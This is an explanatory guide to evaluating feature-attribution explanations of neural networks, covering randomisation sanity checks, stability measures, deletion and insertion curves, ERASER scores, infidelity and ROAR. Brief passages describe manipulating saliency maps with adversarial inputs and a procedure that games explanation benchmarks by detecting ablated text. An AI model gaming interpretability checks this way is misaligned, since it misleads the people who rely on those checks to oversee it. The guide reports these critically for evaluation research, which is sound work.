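# How to evaluate feature-attribution explanations, with and without human subjects

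## What is being evaluated, and the four ways to do it

A feature-attribution method scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to one output of a machine-learning model. These parts, or features, may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a review or the columns of a patient's record. People want these scores because a neural network computes its output from millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why it rated one patient high-risk and not another. But attribution methods make their own assumptions and can give high scores to the wrong features. Wrong scores can look as convincing as right ones, so people need a way to check them before relying on them.

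*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives one example for a table and one for an image. In the first, a model diagnoses a patient with flu. The entries "sneeze" and "headache" get positive scores, and "no fatigue" gets a negative score because it counted against the diagnosis. In the second, Google's image classifier Inception gave a photograph a probability of 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". The scores for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which suggests how the network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one. An attribution is always for one output, so "Labrador" has a different set of scores on the same photograph. A heatmap of the scores over the pixels is called a saliency map.

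### The methods that recur

The plain gradient is the simplest attribution method. For each pixel, it gives the derivative of the class score, or how much the score would change if the pixel changed very slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to draw saliency maps, which takes a single backward pass through the network. The maps tend to be noisy, and the gradient can be zero for a feature that mattered, because the score levelled off before the feature reached its value in the input.

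Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) introduced SmoothGrad to reduce the noise in gradient maps. The method adds random noise to copies of the image, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps. They saw little further change beyond about 50 copies.

Guided Backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), alters the backward pass by discarding negative values at each layer, so that only signals in favour of the output get through. The resulting maps are sharp, but they are no longer gradients. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found in *Grad-CAM* that the maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical on a photograph containing both animals.

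Their own method, Grad-CAM, uses the output of the last convolutional layer, a stack of coarse grids that respond to different visual patterns. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score over that grid, adds the weighted grids and keeps only the positive values. The result separates the cat from the dog but is blurry (14 by 14 cells in the networks they used), so it cannot show which detail of the cat mattered. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches it alongside the plain gradient.

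Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline, a reference input that stands for "feature absent", such as a black image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, move in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and accumulate the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores then add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral.

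LIME needs no gradients. It switches off parts of the input at random (greying out patches of an image, deleting words), records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses a method from game theory. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each one makes to the model's output. One of their examples is a sickness score that equals 5 for fever alone or cough alone, 2 for both together and 0 for neither. For a patient with both, fever adds 5 if it comes first, and if it comes second it moves the score from 5 to 2, a change of −3. The average is 1. The same calculation gives cough 1, and the two add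 up to the patient's score of 2. With many features there are too many combinations to try, so software estimates the average from a sample.

The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation measure how sensitive the output is to each feature, whereas Integrated Gradients and SHAP divide an amount of output among the features (Koenen and Wright, 2024, *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*). In a linear model with coefficient β on feature x, the gradient is β whatever the value of x, but the contribution measured from zero is βx. A feature whose value is zero can therefore have a large gradient but no contribution.

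### One function, two right answers

An attribution can't be checked against a single correct answer, and the product of two numbers is enough to show why. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) applies Integrated Gradients to f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1, using two different baselines.

The straight line from the baseline (0, 0) to the input passes through the points (α, α) as α goes from 0 to 1. The derivative of f with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals α along this line. The integral of α from 0 to 1 is 1/2, so x₁ gets a score of 1/2, and by symmetry so does x₂. The line from the baseline (1, 0) passes through the points (1, α). Here x₁ does not change, so the factor x₁ − x₁′ is zero and x₁ gets a score of 0. The derivative with respect to x₂ is x₁, which stays at 1, so x₂ gets a score of 1.

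The attribution has gone from (1/2, 1/2) to (0, 1) while the function, the input and the output stayed the same. Neither answer contains a mistake, and each adds up to the difference of 1 between input and baseline. The first divides the credit for raising both features from 0 to 1. The second gives the credit for raising x₂ when x₁ was already there. (The plain gradient at the same point is (1, 1), which is also correct, as a statement about slopes.)

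Two attribution methods can disagree even when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The averaging behind SHAP, which covers every order in which the features can change from their baseline values to their input values, gives each feature 1/2, because neither raises the minimum until the other has changed. They call a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective".

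The same thing happens at full scale. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that Integrated Gradients with a black baseline cannot give any credit to the pixels of a black camera, since they do not differ from the baseline. In simulated tabular data, Koenen and Wright gave one feature an average value of 2 and a coefficient of 1. Its average contribution is 2 when measured from zero and 0 when measured from the feature's own mean. They argue that much of the disagreement between well-known methods on real data comes from this choice of baseline, and not mainly from differences in quality.

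A difference in baseline does not excuse every disagreement between methods. Suppose the product function took a third input and ignored it. A method that gave this input a large score would be wrong whatever the baseline, and Sundararajan and colleagues make it an axiom that such an input must score zero. We can see which inputs a written formula ignores, but we can't see this in a trained network. When Integrated Gradients highlighted part of the leaf in a picture of a cabbage butterfly, the method might have been wrong, or the network might have learned that these butterflies sit on leaves. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish a flaw in the method from a flaw in the model or a side effect of altering the image. Smilkov and colleagues describe a similar uncertainty about the speckle in gradient maps, which may be noise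 or may accurately show how the network classifies. So we have no known correct scores for a real model, both because nobody knows which features it used and because even someone who did know would have to choose a baseline before scoring them.

### Correctness, plausibility, comprehension and trust

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) warns against judging an explanation by whether it makes sense, even when there is no answer key to check it against. It distinguishes correctness from plausibility. Correctness, which this paper and many others call faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used. Plausibility is how well it matches what people think should matter, whatever the model used. Two further qualities, comprehension and trust, concern the person who receives the explanation. Comprehension is what they can do with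 the explanation that shows they understand the model, such as predicting its output. Trust is their stated or felt confidence in the model, as distinct from reliance, which is how often they follow its output.

An experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues shows that these can occur separately. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and it learned to label snowy pictures "wolf". They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and then the same ten with LIME's explanations. Twelve students mentioned snow as a possible cue before seeing the explanations, and 25 did afterwards. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. The study had no comparison group, so a second look at the pictures may account for part of the change. Still, the explanations were correct and people understood them,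 even though snow is not a sensible way to tell a wolf from a husky, and they served their purpose by lowering trust. The ten students who trusted the classifier at the start did so before seeing any explanation.

An explanation can also be correct without being understandable to users. If a linear model uses thousands of features, its weights are a perfectly correct explanation of it, but Ribeiro and colleagues observe that no user could be expected to make sense of them.

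It is easy to produce explanations that are plausible but not correct. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that learns from human-written explanations. It produces the kind of reasons people give, with no guarantee that the model's prediction was based on those reasons. They worry most about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a plausible but incorrect explanation, and believes it.

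A thought experiment can separate comprehension from correctness and plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap over text that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to follow the model when the highlights looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. We can extend the example to a heatmap that highlights the first word for every positive output and the last word for every negative one. People would soon predict the output perfectly and get full marks on a test of comprehension, even though the explanation was neither correct nor plausible.

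This matters because researchers have often measured one quality and claimed another. Smilkov and colleagues, who acknowledge that they have no ground truth, compared methods on 200 images by visual coherence, meaning whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. A correct map of the husky classifier would fail that test, because it would highlight the snow in the background. Lundberg and Lee asked online participants to divide the credit for simple scores, such as the fever-and-cough one, and found that their answers agreed with SHAP much more than with LIME. This is better evidence than a judgement by eye, because the participants knew the whole rule. It shows that SHAP divides credit in a way people find natural, but not whether its estimates are right for a network that nobody understands.

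Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of correctness should not involve human judgement, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one. They also argue against a simple pass or fail. An explanation is by definition an approximation, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it is wrong. They consider it more useful to establish how correct a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. Six years later, there is still no agreed measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, says that researchers assess correctness only through proxies, whose results can vary across tasks and models.

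### Four families of test and three tiers of evidence

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) sorts the existing ways of evaluating attributions into four groups. Each suits a different question.

- Sensitivity tests: does the explanation change when the model or the input changes in a way that matters, and stay put otherwise?
- Feature-removal tests: does deleting the highest-scored features do the most damage to the model's output or accuracy?
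- Controlled settings: when an evaluator has built the data or the model so as to know the important features beforehand, do the scores find them?
- Studies with people: does the explanation help someone predict what the model will do, or carry out a task with it?

An evaluator using the first family might replace a network's learned parameters with random numbers and check whether the saliency map changes. For the second, she might blank out the top-scoring pixels and measure how far accuracy falls, though the altered image is an out-of-distribution input, unlike anything in the training data, and accuracy may fall for that reason alone. For the third, she might use a simple dataset whose designers know which pixels determine the answer. Yang and Kim's own benchmark relies on a weaker kind of knowledge, namely how much a feature matters to one model relative to another. They call the fourth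 family human visual assessment, but the name understates what it covers, since the studies they describe there give people a task or have them predict the model's behaviour.

The first three families all concern correctness, but they involve some of the same choices as the attribution methods themselves, such as the choice of baseline. In the earlier example of x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), deleting either feature by setting it to zero drops the output from 1 to 0, so the attribution (1/2, 1/2) scores better than (0, 1). But setting a feature to zero amounts to choosing the baseline (0, 0), and (0, 1) scores worse because it uses a different baseline.

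*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives an older, cross-cutting classification with three tiers, based on who takes part and how real the task is. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal quantity as a proxy for the quality of an explanation. In human-grounded evaluation, ordinary people do a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations, predicting the model's output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation), or saying what would have to change in the input to get a different output. In application-grounded evaluation, people who do the real job use the explanations while doing it, as when doctors make diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim want the results compared with how well explanations written by other humans help with the same job.

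Cost rises with each tier. Functionally grounded tests need only computing time, human-grounded studies need participants and usually ethical approval, and application-grounded studies need experts, whose time is expensive. Yang and Kim's first three families belong to the functionally grounded tier, and their fourth covers the other two tiers. They present their own tests as a cheap check to run first, because there is little point in paying people to work with explanations that credit the wrong features.

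Doshi-Velez and Kim, however, consider evaluation without human subjects most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy it uses. That is a reasonable demand when the proxy is meant to measure usefulness, since an evaluator can compute the proxy, run the study and see whether the two agree. But if Jacovi and Goldberg are right, such a study cannot validate a proxy for correctness, because people can gain from an incorrect explanation and get nothing from a correct one.

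## Testing whether the explanation responds to changes in the model and the input

Even without knowing the correct attribution, an evaluator can test whether an attribution depends on the model. If randomizing a network's learned weights leaves its saliency maps unchanged, the maps did not show what the network had learned. An evaluator can also test whether attribution scores stay roughly the same when a small change to the input barely affects the model's output, as they should.

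### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests of dependence on the model. The first randomises the weights, which are the network's learned parameters:

1. Compute the saliency map for an image with the trained network and keep it as a reference.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers, and recompute the map for the same image and class.
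3. Randomise the next layer down as well, recompute the map, and continue until no learned weights remain. This took 17 stages on Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs.
4. Compare each new map with the reference.

They also randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact, to see which layers a map depends on.

The second test randomises the labels. The evaluator shuffles the labels of the training data, so that a picture of a 3 may be labelled 7, and trains a new network, which can only memorise them. Adebayo and colleagues' networks got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right but did no better than guessing on new images. The evaluator then compares the new network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If the explanation for a CT scan stayed the same after the model was retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it would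 have nothing to do with the relationship between scans and diagnoses. This test takes more computation than the first because it needs a full training run, and Adebayo and colleagues ran it only on two collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (clothes).

Both tests need a measure of how similar two maps are. Spearman rank correlation ranks the pixels of each map by score and measures how well the two rankings agree, from 1 for identical rankings to about 0 for unrelated ones. Adebayo and colleagues computed it on both the signed scores and their absolute values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps patch by patch, and a measure based on the direction of local edges. As a baseline for no similarity, they compared the gradient maps of 50 images with random noise, and all the measures were within 0.002 of zero.

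### Which methods passed

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether attribution maps change when they randomise a network's weights. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's map by Guided Backpropagation's, failed because their maps did not change however much of the network the researchers randomised. One network estimated children's ages from bone X-rays. Guided Backpropagation's maps for the trained network were virtually indistinguishable from those for a copy with entirely random weights, so a radiologist could not have told from the map whether the network had learned anything.

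The result for Integrated Gradients depended on the measure. The outline of a bird was still visible in its maps after several stages of randomisation, and the absolute values of the scores kept much of their order. When the signs were included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The same happened with gradient × input, a simpler method that multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value.

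Multiplication by the input explains this. In a picture of a white digit on black, the background pixels are zero, so their scores are zero whatever the gradient is. Even random gradients therefore produce a map in the shape of the digit, with random signs inside it. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) likewise found that multiplying by the input leads to similar maps regardless of the weights. It also found that the conclusions about images do not carry over directly to text.

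Sundararajan and Taly replied in 2018 that Integrated Gradients passes the test when the evaluator keeps the signs of its scores. Keeping them seems fairer, because the scores are meant to add up to a change in the model's output, and they do so only with their signs.

### Why Guided Backpropagation resembles an edge detector

An edge detector highlights sharp changes in an image's brightness. It uses no trained model, yet its output looks much like a saliency map. Of the methods that Adebayo and colleagues tried, Guided Backpropagation and its variants produced the maps most similar to an edge detector's output. They suggest that the similarity comes from convolution, in which a network slides one small filter over the whole image, and they work through an example network with a single filter. One row of pixels is enough to show the effect.

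In a simple example, the input is a long row of pixels whose brightness jumps from 1 to 3, and the network applies a filter with the arbitrary weights −1, 2 and −0.5. At each pixel, a unit multiplies the brightness of the left neighbour, the pixel itself and the right neighbour by these weights and adds the results. The unit outputs this sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output is the sum of all the units' outputs.

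The sum is 0.5 where the brightness is uniformly 1, and 1.5 where it is uniformly 3, so the units in both regions are active. Each pixel there has a gradient of −1 + 2 − 0.5 = 0.5, whatever its brightness. At the last dark pixel, however, the sum is −1 + 2 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the unit there is inactive and contributes nothing to the gradients of the three pixels it covers. From left to right across the jump, the gradients are 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, −1.5, 1, 0.5, 0.5, so the edge stands out even though the filter is untrained.

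In the deep networks, randomisation changed the plain gradient, but Guided Backpropagation still produced outlines. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2019) reports that Nie and colleagues had already proved in 2018 that Guided Backpropagation reconstructs low-level image features, such as edges, and is insensitive to randomised weights. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues got the same result when they randomised a different network, ResNet-50.

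### Objections to the randomisation test

A network with random weights still responds to its input. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that an MNIST image contains nothing except a digit, so a correct map may highlight the digit for both a trained network and a random one. The two maps are then similar because of the task, and their similarity is not evidence against the method.

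They therefore designed tasks in which trained and random networks should rely on different parts of the image. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each MNIST digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition, each with 99% accuracy. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and both maps differed from a random network's. In another task, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The maps for the trained network highlighted only the espresso, and those for a random network highlighted both.

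These results refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model. However, they come from simple tasks and from example maps that the reader compares by eye, and they don't help the radiologist, whose map looks the same for a trained network and a random one. Yona and Greenfeld agree that a map must depend on the model, but they doubt that the test can separate good methods from bad ones, since the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both pass on their tasks.

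Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object that the test randomises layers from the top down, which leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If a pixel doesn't affect the output of these layers, it can't affect the model's output whatever the weights above them, so a correct method must score it zero both before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues randomised everything above layer 12 of the VGG-16 network, the surface of a lake stayed unimportant and the outline of a fish stayed important.

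Units with strong activations also tend to remain influential when weights are randomised. If one group of units is ten times as active as another of the same size, the formula of Binder and colleagues gives the weaker group at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one under random weights. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes remained correlated with the original ones. If randomisation changes the model only slightly, a correct map should also change only slightly.

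Their other objection concerns the measure of similarity. For each patch of two maps A and B, SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a small constant. Unrelated noise has a covariance of zero, which brings the whole factor close to zero. A "method" that drew fresh noise every time would therefore get one of the best possible results. Gradients in deep networks behave statistically much like noise, so some of the change in gradient maps may have nothing to do with the lost weights.

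Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation has any effect on a map, but that researchers should not use it to rank the methods that pass. They examined the test because its results conflicted with those of a feature-removal test, in which Guided Backpropagation did better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. Their argument about the lower layers does not fully defend Guided Backpropagation, because its maps stayed the same even when every layer was random.

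### Two repaired versions

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test. Their Smooth version randomises the layers from the bottom up, so that no trained layers remain below the random ones. To reduce noise, it averages the maps of 50 slightly altered copies of the image before comparing the two networks. With the noise reduced, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did worse than before, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument, while Guided Backpropagation's result barely changed.

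The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise had favoured the gradient methods, but removing it closed only about a tenth of the gap. The repair also takes much more computation, because the original test needs 18 maps per image on a network with 17 stages, and using 50 copies of the image raises this to 900.

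Their Efficient version needs only two maps, one from the trained network and one from a fully random one, and it does not compare them pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of each map into bins and computes the entropy ξ, which is low when most scores fall into one bin and high when they spread evenly. The result is the relative increase in entropy:

q = (ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained)

Suppose the trained network's explanation puts 90 of 100 pixels in one bin and 10 in another, while the random network's explanation spreads them evenly over four bins. The entropy rises from 0.33 to 1.39, and q is about 3.3. If a method draws the same edges for both networks, q is zero. This measure avoids the trouble with SSIM, but the bins do not record where a pixel is. If randomisation moved all the high scores from the dog to the grass without changing their values, q would also be zero.

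### Changing the input

Max-sensitivity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, is the largest change in an attribution within a small distance of the input. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, defines it as

MAX-SENS(Φ, f, x, r) = max ‖Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

where Φ is the attribution method, f the model, x the input and r the radius. Lower values mean a more stable explanation. Nobody can try every y, so evaluators sample a few and take the largest change they find. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of Integrated Gradients, uses ten samples and r = 0.02. The true maximum may be much larger than the largest change in ten random samples. The cost is the number of samples times the cost of the method, as Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) note in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*.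 If Integrated Gradients takes 50 gradient computations per map, ten samples and the original need 550.

Random samples are especially likely to miss a change that someone has chosen deliberately. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2017) that an attacker can manipulate a saliency map by making such a change to the input. Sarpong and Commey consider it well documented that these attacks can produce arbitrary maps while barely changing the prediction. This matters when the person supplying the input has a stake in what the explanation shows. Inputs can also change by accident, and Repetto and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, examine ordinary corruption such as JPEG compression alongside deliberate manipulation.

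An unstable attribution can still be correct. For example, the plain gradient of min(x₁, x₂) at (1.00, 1.02) is (1, 0), because only the smaller number affects the output. At (1.02, 1.00), about 0.03 away, it is (0, 1). The output is 1.00 at both points, but the attribution changes by 1.41. Both gradients are correct, because the function's slope changes abruptly where x₁ = x₂. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over the surrounding region, so with a noise level of 0.1 it would give about (0.56, 0.44) and (0.44, 0.56), a change of only 0.16.

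For this reason, *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) argues that a stability measure should separate weaknesses in the attribution method from weaknesses in the network. Some evidence suggests that the network contributes. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues replaced the sharp-cornered functions inside a network with smooth ones, the network's explanations scored better on a measure of correctness.

A stable attribution can also be useless. If a method returns the same map for every input, then Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x) is always zero and its max-sensitivity is perfect. Other scores that penalise only changes in the map have the same weakness, including the one in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026). One remedy is to use the model's output in the score as well. *There is More to Attention* (2025) describes a score that uses the map to predict how the output will change near the input, which an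 unrelated fixed map would do badly.

In practice, max-sensitivity may fail to detect even random explanations. *Meta-evaluating stability measures* (2024) tested it on perfect explanations taken from a decision tree, and it gave the expected value of 0.000. When both the explanations and the predictions were random numbers, it gave 0.011 instead of the expected 1.0. The paper attributes this to a rule that counts only altered inputs whose prediction stays close to the original prediction. The definition in *DocXEval* has no such rule, so the finding may not apply to every implementation, but an evaluator should test the software on random maps before trusting a low value.

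Stability may have other uses. *Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026) assesses seven metrics for explanations in medical imaging and, as its title indicates, proposes robustness as a stand-in for relevance to doctors. This proposal concerns usefulness, and a map could be useful without being correct.

### What a pass and a fail license

Failing a test rules a method out only for particular purposes. Adebayo and colleagues would reject a method for a task if its map stays the same under a change that matters for that task. For example, someone debugging a network wants to know what it learned, so the map should change when the learned weights are randomised. Given the objections to the randomisation test, failing it counts most when the evaluator has randomised every layer, kept the signs of the scores, and chosen a task on which a random network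 would rely on different features. High max-sensitivity is a weaker reason to reject a method, since the model's output may also change abruptly near that input.

Passing a test shows only that the explanation has the dependence that the test measured. Khakzar and colleagues call passing the randomisation test a necessary requirement, and Gevaert and colleagues leave the test out of their benchmark because it gives no numerical measure of quality. A method can pass both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests and have perfect max-sensitivity even though its scores have no connection with the features that the network used. For example, a program could use the network's weights to seed a random-number generator and return the same noise as the map for every input. New weights would produce an unrelated map, which is all that the two tests require. The map would never change with the input, so its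 max-sensitivity would be zero.

Researchers still conclude more than this when a method passes. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the weights of its own image classifier, found that the maps changed, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result shows only that the maps depend on the weights. Designers can also build a method with the test in mind. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified gradient × input and another method to use the gradients of all the labels instead of only the chosen one, and both then passed. The paper says the change "possibly" improves the maps too, but passing the test doesn't show whether it does.

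## Removing the highest-scored features and measuring the damage

Unlike sensitivity tests, feature-removal tests check directly whether the highest-scored features mattered to the model. An evaluator removes features in order of score and records how the output changes.

### Deletion and insertion curves

The most common removal test is deletion, also known as pixel flipping, which Samek and colleagues proposed in 2015. It has four steps:

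1. Compute the attribution for one input and one class, and rank the features from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Replace the top feature, or the top few, with a baseline value such as black or the average colour of the dataset, and record the model's output for that class.
3. Replace the next features in the ranking as well, record the output again, and continue to a chosen stopping point.
4. Plot the output against the number of features removed and compute the area under the curve. A small area means that the output fell quickly, as it should if the top features mattered most.

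Suppose a model computes f = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, the input is (1, 1, 1), and the baseline for every feature is 0. Removing the features in the right order, x₁, x₂, x₃, takes the output from 6 to 3, then 1, then 0. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 4.5 + 2 + 0.5 = 7. The reverse order gives outputs of 6, 5, 3 and 0 and an area of 5.5 + 4 + 1.5 = 11. Of all possible orders, the first gives the smallest area, which is the best score, and the reverse gives the largest.

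Insertion, which Petsiuk and colleagues added in 2018, starts from an input of only baseline values and restores the highest-scored features first, so a large area is good. In the example, the right order gives outputs of 0, 3, 5 and 6, and the area is 11. Deleting features in the reverse order, lowest-scored first, gives the same outputs backwards, because restoring x₁ alone leaves the same input as deleting x₂ and x₃. *READ* (2026), which explains video classifiers, therefore does not report reverse-order deletion separately. Like *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), it subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area. This combined score is 11 − 7 = 4 for the right order and −4 for the reverse order.

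Both tests take little compute, since each step runs the model once. But they use only the ranking of the features, so the scores (3, 2, 1) and (100, 2, 1) give the same area under the curve, although the second set greatly exaggerates the importance of x₁.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity

For text, an explanation often picks out a set of words, a rationale, and leaves the rest unranked. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for such explanations, defined two scores for them:

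comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

Here m(x)ⱼ is the probability that the model gives to its predicted class j for the text x, r is the rationale, and x∖r is the text without the rationale. A good rationale should have high comprehensiveness, because removing it should lower the probability of class j substantially, and low sufficiency, because the rationale alone should give nearly the same probability as the full text. Applied to the outputs in the numerical example, the same formulas give {x₁, x₂} a comprehensiveness of 6 − 1 = 5 and a sufficiency of 6 − 5 = 1, while {x₃} has a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 5.

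Infidelity tests the size of the scores as well as their order. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined it as

INFD(Φ, f, x) = E[(I·Φ(f, x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

where I is a random change to the input, Φ(f, x) is the attribution, and E is the average over many such changes. The product I·Φ is the drop in output that the attribution predicts, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the drop that occurs. Lower values are better. (The formula treats scores as slopes. A contribution must first be divided by the feature's distance from its baseline, which is 1 in the example.)

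The attribution (3, 2, 1) predicts every change to f = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ exactly, so its infidelity is zero for any perturbation I. For the attribution (2, 2, 2), infidelity depends on I. If I removes one feature at random, the possible squared errors are 1, 0 and 1, so the infidelity is 2/3. If I always removes all three features, the predicted and actual drops are both 6, so the infidelity is zero, as it would be even for (0, 0, 6).

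Yeh and colleagues proved that several well-known methods are each the best possible for some choice of I. The plain gradient is best for tiny changes to one feature at a time. Occlusion, which scores each feature by how much the output drops when it is removed, is best when features are removed one at a time, and SHAP is best for a particular distribution over subsets of features. An evaluator who chooses the changes can therefore decide which method wins. For images, Yeh and colleagues suggested removing random squares, because when scattered pixels are removed, the neighbouring pixels still show most of the same information. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) still includes the measure among the criteria it examines.

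### Inputs unlike anything in the training data

All these measures run the model on inputs with parts missing, and a photograph full of grey pixels is out of distribution. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, using a ResNet-50 that classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks that they trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information needed for the task, but the original network could not use it because it had not been trained on such images.

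Images become less natural as more pixels are removed, so a removal test without retraining can make a ranking look accurate because of damage that almost any ranking would cause. Gevaert and colleagues limit the problem by stopping after removing 15% of the pixels, as the original test did.

The supplier of a model can also exploit the problem. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that detects when a text lacks its rationale or consists only of the rationale, and changes the model's output in those cases. On questions about clinical trials, this raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen rationales from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, stayed at 58.2.

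### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to separate lost information from unfamiliar input:

1. Train a network and compute an attribution for every image in both the training set and the test set.
2. In every image, replace the top 10% of pixels with the average value of each colour channel. Make further copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
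3. Train new networks from scratch on each altered dataset, five for each level of removal, because training results vary a little.
4. Measure their average accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the attribution found the informative pixels.

As controls they used a random ranking and a Sobel filter, which is a simple edge detector. Neither depends on the model, so a useful attribution should beat both. These are the results on ImageNet with 90% of the pixels removed:

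| Ranking of the pixels | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94% |
| Plain gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (of the gradient) | 11.09% |
| VarGrad (of the gradient) | 10.41% |

The three basic methods did worse than chance. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients of several noisy copies of the image before averaging them, did far better. So did VarGrad, which takes the variance of those gradients, but ordinary SmoothGrad did not.

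Part of the poor result comes from the signs of the scores. A ranking from highest to lowest puts strongly negative pixels last, even though they may have strongly affected the output. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores of the basic methods, all three did slightly better than random. Whether a method beats chance may therefore depend on whether the evaluator ranks the signed scores or their absolute values.

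A variant of this test keeps the highest-scored pixels and removes the rest before retraining. The methods scored much more alike in this version, so it distinguishes between them less well.

### Whether ROAR tests the right model

An attribution explains the original network, but ROAR measures the accuracy of retrained networks. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their benchmark for this reason. A retrained network can use other parts of the image, so in their view ROAR measures which pixels are informative in the data rather than which pixels the original network used.

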